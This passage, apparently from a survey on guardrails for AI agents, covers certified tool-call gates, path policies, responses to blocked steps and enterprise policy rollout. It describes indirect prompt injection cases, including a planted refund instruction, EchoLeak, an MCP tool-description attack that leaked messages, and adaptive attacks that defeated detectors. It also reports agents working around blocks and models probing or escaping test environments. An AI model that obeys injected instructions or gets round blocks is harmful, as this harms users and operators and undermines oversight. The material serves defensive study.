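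Ray ran into this problem with instructions from AgentDojo, which contained only 35 violations. At a 5% target for a single check, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges. At 10%, a gate using the small open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. On a different set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% target with only 3% false blocks. Both tests are small, but they suggest that a certified gate blocks few legitimate actions when the judge separates them well from violations, and far more when it doesn't.

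Even a valid certificate guarantees only an average result over the calibration sets that the team might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a worse one. It does not cover false blocks, and it fails if an attacker changes what violations look like to the judge.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found similar limits for systems that release a model's answer only when a score is high enough. If 24% of a model's answers are wrong and the target is 10% among released answers, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of all answers, however good the score is. If the score is uninformative, it must withhold every answer. When Kotte reused thresholds on new datasets on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, the released answers missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

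Thresholds sometimes still work after the tools change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated thresholds on three parts of AgentDojo and tested them on the fourth, which had different tools. Separate thresholds for different fields of a tool call stayed within a 2% limit in all 24 conditions, while a method that controlled only the overall risk did so in 12. A team that adds new tools should still retest its thresholds.

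### Why unguarded runs can mislead

The frontier and the certificate are easiest to measure on recordings of agents that ran without a gate. But a gate changes what happens next, and Ray proves with a small example that these recordings may not contain enough information to predict the result.

Two hypothetical agents each take two steps. In both, the first step is a violation 10% of the time, and the second step is always compliant if nothing blocks the first. The judge gives every step the same score. Recordings made without a gate are statistically identical for the two agents.

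A gate that must never miss a violation has to block every first step, because the scores are useless. Agent A responds to the block with a compliant second step, which the gate can allow. Agent B responds with a violation half the time, so the gate has to block its second step too. On average, the gate blocks 0.9 compliant steps per run for A and 1.4 for B. Analyzing the recordings could not have revealed this difference, because it appears only after a block.

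Real agents also change course after a block, as Ray found by rerunning them with a gate in place. Replaying recorded conversations can't show how an agent would respond to a block, but it can catch a rule that would stop most successful work, as it did for Yu and colleagues.

### Policies on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that the violations organisations care about usually lie in a sequence of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending an email. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) and *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) make similar arguments against checking each action in isolation.

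Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ). Its inputs are the agent's identity, the path of steps so far, the proposed next step, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Its output is the probability that the next step would break the policy. Of their eight example policies, three need only the agent's identity and registration details or the time of day. The other five depend on the path:

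| Policy | What the gate must remember | Can it enforce the rule exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a personal-data check before using personal data | Whether the check has run | Yes, but the check itself may err |
| Get human approval before an external action | Whether someone has approved | Yes |
| Limit external messages after reading sensitive data | The highest sensitivity level so far | Yes, with correct labels and a fixed cut-off |
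| Keep two departments' data apart | Which side's data each agent has accessed | Yes, if the shared record is up to date |
| Limit the length of a run | The number of steps | Yes |

All five policies are safety properties once someone sets the cut-offs, and checking each one takes little memory. Basin et al. (2012) had already listed history-based access control among the policies that Schneider's monitors can enforce. *VIGIL* (2026) treats rules about the order of an agent's actions in the same way, and AWS's Dogwood can express several of them. So the argument is a good reason to give a gate memory, but a gate can still enforce these policies.

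CaMeLoT can check some path-dependent policies before a run starts, for example that a plan never isolates a computer from the network without approval. Kaptein and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that path-dependent policies can only be enforced at runtime. Their framework is also subject to the limits on duties and information flow.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the proposal. The paper combines policies with the formula 1 − ∏(1 − π), which gives the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 65%, even if the same harmless phrase triggered all ten. Two of the three authors work for the company behind the product that the paper describes. In that product, the scores measure severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations. Calibration would take many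 labelled runs, and by Ray's argument at least some should come from agents working behind the gate.

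## How do tool use and retrieved documents get past guardrails?

Anyone who can write text that an agent will later read can try to exploit a guardrail's errors. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in such text, for example a document or a tool's result, to steer the agent against its user or operator. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, credit Greshake and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2023. The user is innocent and usually unaware of the instructions, whereas in the older, direct form of the attack, the user types them.

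### Instructions in documents, web pages and email

Suppose a supplier's document contains an instruction to refund $450 on an order that nobody has complained about. A customer asks the retailer's agent an ordinary question, and the agent retrieves the document and issues the refund. The input check passes the customer's message because it is harmless. The tool-call checks allow the refund because the agent has permission to use the refund tool and the amount is under the $500 limit. Each check works as intended, but none tests whether the customer asked for the refund.

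Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old flaw in which websites inserted a visitor's text into a database command and the database ran part of that text as a command. Programmers fixed this by setting the command's structure before adding the visitor's text, which works because a database language's grammar separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear, so the same fix isn't available inside the model.

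Attackers are already using indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Check Point, another security company, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. This figure counts detected attempts, so it gives little indication of how many succeeded.

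The usual first remedy is to check retrieved material before it enters the model's context. AWS warns that guardrails on each agent's model don't inspect the data that agents exchange through tools, so one badly designed agent can pass harmful content to the others. The retailer therefore needs to check both outside documents and any output that one agent passes to another.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can draw on users' email, had a vulnerability of this kind, known as EchoLeak. Microsoft published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an outsider could use instructions in an email to extract sensitive data without any action by the recipient. Checking what employees typed would not have caught these instructions, because they arrived by email.

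Positive Technologies attributes the failure to a lack of isolation between trust boundaries, meaning that a stranger's text could influence what Copilot did with confidential data. Information-flow rules like FORGE's address this class of failure.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before disclosing it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) labels the product as exclusively hosted, so customers presumably had no update to install. Published severity scores differ. Microsoft's record, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives a score of 9.3 out of 10 but describes exploit code as unproven. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5, which counts no effects beyond the vulnerable component.

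### Misleading tool descriptions

The tool descriptions in a model's context can contain injected instructions too. With MCP, the server that offers a tool also supplies its description, and the server may be malicious.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a server that posed as a harmless novelty. As SmarterArticles recounts, a description from that server changed how an agent used a legitimate WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to a stranger. The approval prompt, in which a user confirms that an agent may use a tool, failed to stop this because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and the attack didn't need approval for the malicious one.

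The retailer can reduce this risk by allowing only tool servers that its security team has reviewed. Its gateway can also store each approved description and withhold any tool whose description later changes. An exact rule on recipients also helps, because it checks the address in the tool call, regardless of the description that led the model to choose that address.

### Harm spread over permitted calls

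Reading a document, opening an internal file and sending an email can each be permitted but cause harm in combination, so checks on single calls miss it. Palumbo and colleagues tested such a case with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, using an outside document that contained instructions to send top-secret material to an attacker. An agent whose prompt forbade this sent the material in all five trials. With FORGE, a guardrail that keeps track of earlier steps, no attack succeeded under any of three policy configurations, and the agent still completed every harmless version of the task. Five trials of one scenario are a small sample, but the prompt failed in every trial, so it can't be relied on as a safeguard. Tracking earlier steps is the remedy, though FORGE raised the average time per scenario from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1, depending on the policy.

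### Checks that nobody switched on

Some content gets through because no check ran. In Foundry, a guardrail scans tool calls and tool responses only if someone has configured it to. Microsoft describes an agent whose guardrail checks the user's messages and the final reply for violent content, but doesn't scan tool calls or the material they return. An administrator who sees that the agent has a guardrail could easily assume that it covers retrieved documents.

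For troubleshooting, Microsoft advises confirming that the guardrail includes both tool points and that the project has the necessary preview features enabled. AWS's sample code has a similar setting, a list of tools to check. If the list is filled in, the code skips any tool added to the agent later until someone adds it to the list. Leaving the list empty is the safer default because the code then checks every tool. A harmless test case in a tool's result will show whether either check is running.

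### Classifiers and reworded attacks

When the check does run, it is often a classifier that scores text for signs of injection. Such a classifier may learn how known attacks are worded rather than what makes them attacks. It can then do very well on familiar examples but poorly on reworded versions of them. Narisetty and colleagues report that one detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test set.

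Most published results come from static benchmarks, which use attacks written before the defence existed. An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers reported attack success close to zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including the injection detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor, and human testers reached 100%.

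Those tests show the worst case. Ma and colleagues point out that the attackers had full knowledge of the defence and a great deal of computing power, and that people often helped to generate the attacks. Ma and colleagues wanted a more realistic test that needed fewer resources, so they gave their automated attacker a small budget and let it learn only whether an attempt succeeded. They ran it against ten defences and five models on tasks such as banking, shopping and coding.

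On agents using GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of those five, the exception being Progent, which restricts tool calls instead of trying to recognise attacks. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a current agent. They are still good evidence that a score on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading.

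A retailer can add examples of each new attack to its classifier, much as Uber adds entries to its central blocklist, but this helps only against attacks that someone has already seen.

### What developers report about their models

A guardrail has less to catch if the model ignores injected instructions, and developers have made a lot of progress on this. The figures below are from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which it publishes in documents called system cards. Narisetty and colleagues reproduce the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat reproduces those for Opus 4.6, and TechFeed reproduces the rest.

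| Model | Test | Success after one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63.0% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface | 17.8% without safeguards | After 200: 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
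| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows use the same test. That test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and it draws on 1,130 attacks. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes because Claude models had almost reached the limit of an earlier benchmark. On this test, Opus 5 cut the attack success rate after 15 attempts by nearly two-thirds. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the indirect-injection benchmark.

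The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try more than once. A retailer's agent, for example, may read email from anyone. Further attempts help less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. At 4.7% per attempt, about 99% of attacks on Opus 4.5 would then succeed within 100 attempts (1 − 0.953^100), but the measured rate was 63.0%. Successes were presumably concentrated in certain scenarios, while attacks in others failed however often they were repeated.

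How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the agent's job. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, more than half of the attacks eventually succeeded, even with safeguards. A company should therefore look for results on agents that work like its own.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent processes, were much harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of automated direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in August 2026. The average for indirect attacks was 3.77%, compared with 3.32% and 2.94% for the two other GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic notes that these figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the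 probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Many security researchers doubt that better detection will ever be enough. They assume that some injected instructions will reach the model and influence it, so they limit what the agent can do.

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about returns wouldn't get a refund tool, so no document could make it issue a refund. Progent applies the same principle to individual tool calls.

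A second approach attaches labels to data. In an integrity model from 1977, reading untrusted material lowers a program's level of trust, and a program at the lower level may not authorise important actions. Under this rule, the retailer's agent could still answer a question after reading a stranger's document, but it couldn't issue a refund unless a trusted person confirmed it. FIDES, a system from 2025, labels data for trustworthiness and confidentiality and checks the labels before an action.

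CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent into two language models and an interpreter, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. The privileged model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan. The quarantined model processes untrusted material but can't call tools. The interpreter, a separate program, carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

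Suppose a manager asks the retailer's agent to find the total in a supplier's report and email it to Ana. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the report, extract the total, and send it to Ana. The quarantined model then reads the report and returns the total. If the report contains an instruction to email the customer list to someone else, the agent won't follow it, because the plan has no such step and the model that read the instruction has no email tool. The report could still contain a false total. The interpreter records that the total came from the report, so a policy can stop the agent from using it in certain actions, such as a payment.

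### What the limits cost

These defences stop most attacks, but agents using them complete fewer tasks. The table compares results on AgentDojo when agents are under attack. The first two rows come from Narisetty and colleagues, and the last two from Palumbo and colleagues.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None within its threat model | 77%, against 84% without it |
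| Progent, with a 7-billion-parameter model | 4.2%, against 25.8% without it | 27.1%, against 45.2% without it |
| Information-flow labels | About the same as FORGE | 34.4%, against 72.5% with a prompt defence alone |
| FORGE | 0.9%, against 14.1% with a prompt defence alone | 63.8%, against 72.5% with a prompt defence alone |

The tests used different models and baselines, so each defence should be compared only with its own baseline. FORGE reduced task completion more when there was no attack than when there was one. Without an attack, completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and the information-flow policy reduced it to 33.2%, a rate few companies would accept for harmless work.

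These defenses also add computing and development work. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, and developers have to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent, but in Narisetty and colleagues' test it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because a language model kept writing and updating the policy. FORGE also works with existing agents. Its rules were already written, so it raised the median running time on AgentDojo by only about 6%.

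*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design for companies that can't retrain a model and need verifiable control over how it handles untrusted text. It also identifies a weakness in CaMeL's plans, which are written in a restricted form of Python. Some features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

### Do these defences survive adaptive attacks?

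Classifiers seemed to work very well until attackers adapted to them, and researchers have mostly tested the newer defences on fixed attacks too. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent against attacks designed to get around it. They used three groups of AgentDojo tasks with a small open model and repeated the experiment three times. The adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard ones.

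This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one kind of adaptive attack, by hand, and they suspect that adapting it also made it less persuasive to the agent. In one of the three groups of tasks, the small model ignored every injected instruction even without a defence, so the defence couldn't show any benefit. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds security tools on this approach. Ma and colleagues' result for Progent is more convincing because their attacker used feedback from repeated attempts and defeated several other defences.

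Exact rules should also hold up better than classifiers. To get past a classifier, an attacker only has to make hostile text look harmless. To get past a rule on recipients, the attacker has to cause harm through a permitted recipient or corrupt the facts the rule uses, because rewording the text doesn't change the address in a tool call. This protection extends only to what the rule covers, and it is weaker when a language model writes or updates the rules during the task, as in Progent.

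### Where the two approaches disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which defence a company should rely on when the other fails. Developers who improve detection don't generally claim that it will catch every attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks on its browser agent by retraining the model and strengthening safeguards, but warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. Narisetty and colleagues favour strict limits on actions but still consider detection useful as one layer among several.

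The case for detection depends on what people want agents to do. Ma and colleagues classify users' requests by how much they specify. "Refund $40 on order 12345" specifies the action and its details. "Pay the bill in this email" specifies the action but takes the details from the email. "Deal with this email" lets whoever wrote the email choose the action too. Attacks succeeded much more often on requests of the last kind, and Ma and colleagues observe that people typically leave at least some details to the agent.

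Strict limits help least when the agent must act on what an email says. The agent can't do the work if a rule makes it ignore the email's contents, but if the rule trusts them, an attacker can choose the action. RTBAS (another system based on data labels) and CaMeL both ask the user to confirm such actions. But people who see many confirmation requests tend to approve them without reading, and an attacker can try to make a harmful request look routine. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

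Labels can also be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats it as trusted because the user supplied it. The deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted by default. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work. CaMeL's developers have also shown that their system can leak information indirectly, through the way a plan runs, even when no tool call breaks a policy.

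The case for strict limits is strong for the retailer's refund agent, because its important actions are few and well defined and the order system can confirm whether a customer has asked for a refund. The losses in the table are a poor guide to this agent's losses, because many AgentDojo tasks require an agent to act on details it finds in documents. A general office assistant does a much wider range of work, so its owner will probably have to rely more on the model's own resistance and on classifiers, at least for reversible actions.

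Limits on an agent's actions, including CaMeL's, don't protect people from misleading answers. A planted document could make the retailer's staff assistant report that a dangerous product is safe without the agent calling a forbidden tool or sending data to an outsider. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals. A company worried about it has to check the content of documents and replies, even though such checks make errors.

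## What happens to an agent's work when a step is blocked?

When a policy denies a $620 refund, the refund function doesn't run, but the agent carries on. Its tool call still needs a response, so the harness has to put one in the context where the result would have gone. The simplest response is a bare refusal, such as "not executed". The agent might then repeat the call, or treat the refusal as a payment system outage and tell the customer to try again tomorrow. If the refusal also explained that refunds of $500 or more need a supervisor's approval, the agent could ask for it. Instead of refusing the call, the software could alter it, pause until a person approves it, or end the run.

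### Does a reason help?

Sankar and colleagues built LeanGuard, a monitor that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean 4. They ran 278 τ²-bench tasks in three ways: with no guard, with bare refusals, and with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The agents used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
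|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed records | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | None | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later completed properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, because LeanGuard only releases calls that its policy allows. Agents completed significantly fewer tasks when refusals came without reasons. The drop was smaller when refusals included reasons, but both that drop and the difference between the two kinds of refusal could have been due to chance. There is better evidence that reasons help agents fix a blocked action. Agents repeated the same call and were refused again after 30% of refusals without a reason, compared with 22% of refusals with one.

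A reason is useful because the policy ruled out the action altogether in only 153 of its 1,613 refusals. In 298 cases the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer, and in 185 it lacked the customer's approval. Another 252 calls had wrong argument values. In most of the rest, the agent tried to use a tool that belonged to someone else or to repeat something already done.

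The drop in completion was concentrated in retail, where the rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even when agents were given reasons for blocked calls. Airline and telecom agents did slightly better with the guard than without it. One retail rule, stricter than the benchmark's own policy, accounted for 158 of the blocked calls, so it may explain part of the drop.

Giving a model the reason a step was blocked may help partly because it makes the model try again. *Think Before You Act* tested this by sending back every proposed change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. With GPT-4.1, this did not help with airline tasks, while JevAct's actual checks raised completion from 50% to 72% in a single trial. With gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change helped as much as JevAct's checks. JevAct's large gains in telecom also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

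### When a block helps the agent finish

Blocking a call can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied airline tools that carry out any well-formed request, including ones the airline's policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket it shouldn't, the tool reports success and the agent tells the customer that everything went well. In 78% of the failures observed in the study, the final records were wrong although no tool had returned an error.

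Four checks, each a short program, read the database before a change. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. The others cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, completion rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts when the checks were added. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement. The share of tasks that the agent completed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

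Most of the gain came from tasks in which a check blocked something, as one would expect if the checks were responsible. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents without the checks almost always failed this task, while agents with them succeeded in all 16 attempts because the cancellation check uses the booking record instead of relying on the customer's claims.

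Nearly all the improvement came from that cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A company that looked only at the overall result would keep both checks because it wouldn't see the baggage check's errors.

The approach also fails in some settings:

- If the tools already enforce the policy, there is no silent damage to prevent. In a small retail test with such tools, completion went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. A faulty check had also blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.
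- The agent may not find another way forward. In one airline task it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.
- The rule may require judgement that a short program can't supply.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the policy but tested them on tasks from the same benchmark, and they didn't separate the effect of the block from that of the reason that came with it. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

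LeanGuard did not produce a similar gain, probably because its agents did much less damage to begin with. Without a guard, only 28 of their 1,390 conversations contained a known forbidden call that changed records. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini triggered at least one block in 83 of 250 attempts. The retailer can therefore expect a guardrail to improve its agents' work only if those agents often break the rules and its tools allow it.

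### What the agent tries next

A block changes the context, and the model's next proposal depends on the context. Ray, who proved that recordings of unguarded agents can't always predict how guarded ones will perform, also measured the difference by running agents again with a gate in place. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, worked on AgentDojo tasks while documents and tool results contained injected instructions. It made 949 attempts with no gate and 949 with each of two gates. The lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a high threshold for blocking, and the stricter one used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a lower threshold:

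| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 of 949 | 30 of 949 | 4 of 949 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks because it blocked most actions of any kind. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

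Ray then ran 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block can send the agent down a different path on which an attack works. That is plausible, but some of these cases are probably noise, because two runs of the same 389 combinations without any gate had 45 and 38 successful attacks.

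More capable agents can keep trying after a step is blocked. In most of the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A refusal must therefore hold at every later step. If the retailer's policy denies a $620 refund, it must also deny any other action the agent proposes that would have the same effect, until a supervisor approves it. This is easiest to enforce when the rule limits the effect itself. For example, a limit on the total refunded on an order, kept in the payment system, still applies if the agent uses a different tool or hands the case to another agent, while a limit on one argument of one function may not. Classifiers need extra care because each new attempt is another chance for them to allow the action by mistake.

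JevAct, which lets the next proposal through after two flags, would make a refund limit worthless.

### Altering the call

Some blocked calls have an obvious correction. If refunds must go back to the original card and the agent names a different one, software can substitute the right card. But it shouldn't reduce a $620 refund to $499 just because the smaller amount would be allowed. The customer would be $121 short, and the agent might still tell them they got a full refund.

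Sankar and colleagues built a search for safe corrections. It goes through a short list of possible edits, discards any that would change what the user wanted, and returns the first one that Lean can prove the policy allows. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong argument values, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction sent a refund to the order's original payment method.

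The search ran only after the conversations had ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have finished more tasks with it. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The correction may not explain this difference, because an agent that notices its own mistake may also be doing better in other ways.

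If the retailer does alter calls, the harness should return the altered version to the model so that the agent's reply to the customer matches what happened. The altered call also needs to go through the ordinary check, because the order may have changed in the meantime.

### Asking a person

Pausing for approval suits the $620 refund, because the policy allows the refund once a supervisor agrees. The harness saves the run, shows the supervisor the order and the amount, and continues when the supervisor answers. The customer has to wait, which could take anywhere from a minute to a weekend.

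The approval should cover one exact call. In LeanGuard, a customer's confirmation applies to a particular action with particular arguments, works once, and lapses if the relevant records change. Looser forms of consent cause mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides, in place of the user, whether the company's coding agent may run a command. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

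People make worse mistakes when software asks for their approval too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more troubling controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

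Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. These limitations explain the decline during a session less easily. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it describes the classifier as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

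People do object when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though perhaps often because they would rather do the work another way. So the retailer should require approval only for refunds that are large and uncommon. With a $500 threshold, a supervisor might see a handful of requests a day and look up each order. With a $20 threshold, the same supervisor would soon approve requests without reading them, and refunds would be slower with little extra protection.

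### Ending the run

The most drastic response is to stop the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task makes sense when the attempt suggests that the agent can't be trusted to continue.

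A request for a $620 refund doesn't suggest that, since the customer paid $620 and wants it back. Ending the run at the first block would also discard a lot of legitimate work, because even when the false-block rate is low, the chance of at least one false block grows over a long run.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, it ends the run. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session, and an agent that keeps trying blocked actions doesn't get unlimited attempts. The retailer could use lower limits for refunds, since a customer will rarely need more than one or two.

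A run can end after the harness has sent a refund request but before the payment system has replied. LeanGuard records each permitted call before sending it. If a call's outcome is unknown, LeanGuard treats a single-use action as already used and doesn't retry it automatically. Whoever takes over the case can then check whether the customer has the money before sending the refund again.

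## How does one policy change reach many agents, and whose rule wins?

When the retailer's finance department lowers the refund limit from $500 to $300, one person edits one policy. The agents keep working under the old limit until the new one reaches the component that checks their calls. How long that takes depends on how the company distributes its policies. If a department has also set its own limit, the software needs a way to choose between the two.

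### One change at PayPal

PayPal's *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this process. It describes the gateway through which the company's staff and applications access language models. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

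Suppose a PayPal business unit wants to lower each person's monthly spending cap on the largest models from $500 to $300 (the amounts are invented). An administrator enters the new cap. The control plane validates it, waits for any required approval, and writes it to a database with an audit record. PayPal calls this revision "saved", but it doesn't affect anyone's requests yet.

A program called a projector then turns the stored records into a bundle, a single versioned package that contains the policies, the data on who may use which model, and a snapshot of the company's reporting lines. The same records always produce the same bundle. The gateway runs as several identical copies, called replicas, and each one regularly checks whether the bundle has changed. If it has, the replica downloads the new bundle and loads it without restarting, and the revision is then "enforced".

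PayPal's management interface reports the saved and enforced revisions separately, so the administrator can tell when a change is live. The difference matters most in an emergency, such as when a security team bans a model after a leak, because a saved ban has no effect until it is enforced. For a short time, some replicas presumably have the new bundle and others the old one, so two identical requests could get different answers. Anyone buying such a gateway should find out how often its replicas check for changes.

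Once enforced, a spending cap counts all spending that month, including spending from before the cap was written. The gateway keeps a running total for each person and model, and the cap limits a sum of those totals. If a developer has already spent $340 on the models it covers when the cap is lowered to $300, the gateway blocks their next request to those models, perhaps in the middle of a task, but they can still use other models.

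A rule can also start to cover new people or models without anyone editing it. PayPal's rules can select models by tag, so an existing cap on "frontier" models covers a new model as soon as an administrator gives it that tag and the next bundle goes out. Access rules name leaders instead of teams, so if a reorganisation moves a team to a different leader, the team's access and budgets change. This saves a lot of editing, but a change in the staff directory can also change what an agent may do.

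These spending and access rules apply only to requests made on behalf of a person. PayPal governs its business applications separately, through each application's registration. A customer-service agent like the retailer's would probably count as an application, so the rules in this example wouldn't cover it.

### The companion gateway for tools

At PayPal, a separate MCP Hub, not the model gateway, decides which tools an agent may use. Sasidharan and colleagues list routing tool calls through the same entry point as model calls as work in progress. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes the tool gateway, which offers more than 2,000 tools. The paper gives the number of servers behind it as more than 200 in some places and more than 100 in others.

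Agents used to receive the full list of tools at the start of every conversation, which took up 70% of the model's context. They now receive two tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs whatever the search finds. This design was mainly meant to save space, and it cut the tool definitions from 140,200 tokens to about 1,300, but it also helps changes spread. When an administrator approves a new server, its tools enter the search index immediately, and any agent on that version of the gateway can find them with its next search. Deactivating a server removes its tools from the index.

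Cached tool definitions can delay this. The gateway keeps them in three caches, one of which holds them for up to 24 hours. A scheduled job therefore looks for servers whose definitions have changed, clears the caches and fetches the new versions.

Removing a tool from the index doesn't remove it from an agent's context. An agent that found the refund tool ten minutes ago still has the tool's name and list of arguments, so it can still try to call it. To withdraw a tool completely, the gateway also has to refuse calls to it.

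### Organisation-wide guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

AWS customers can also distribute content guardrails from one place, though they once needed every development team's help to do so. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes account permissions that make AWS refuse any call without the required guardrail. Under these permissions, every application has to name that guardrail, so switching to a different one means changing every application.

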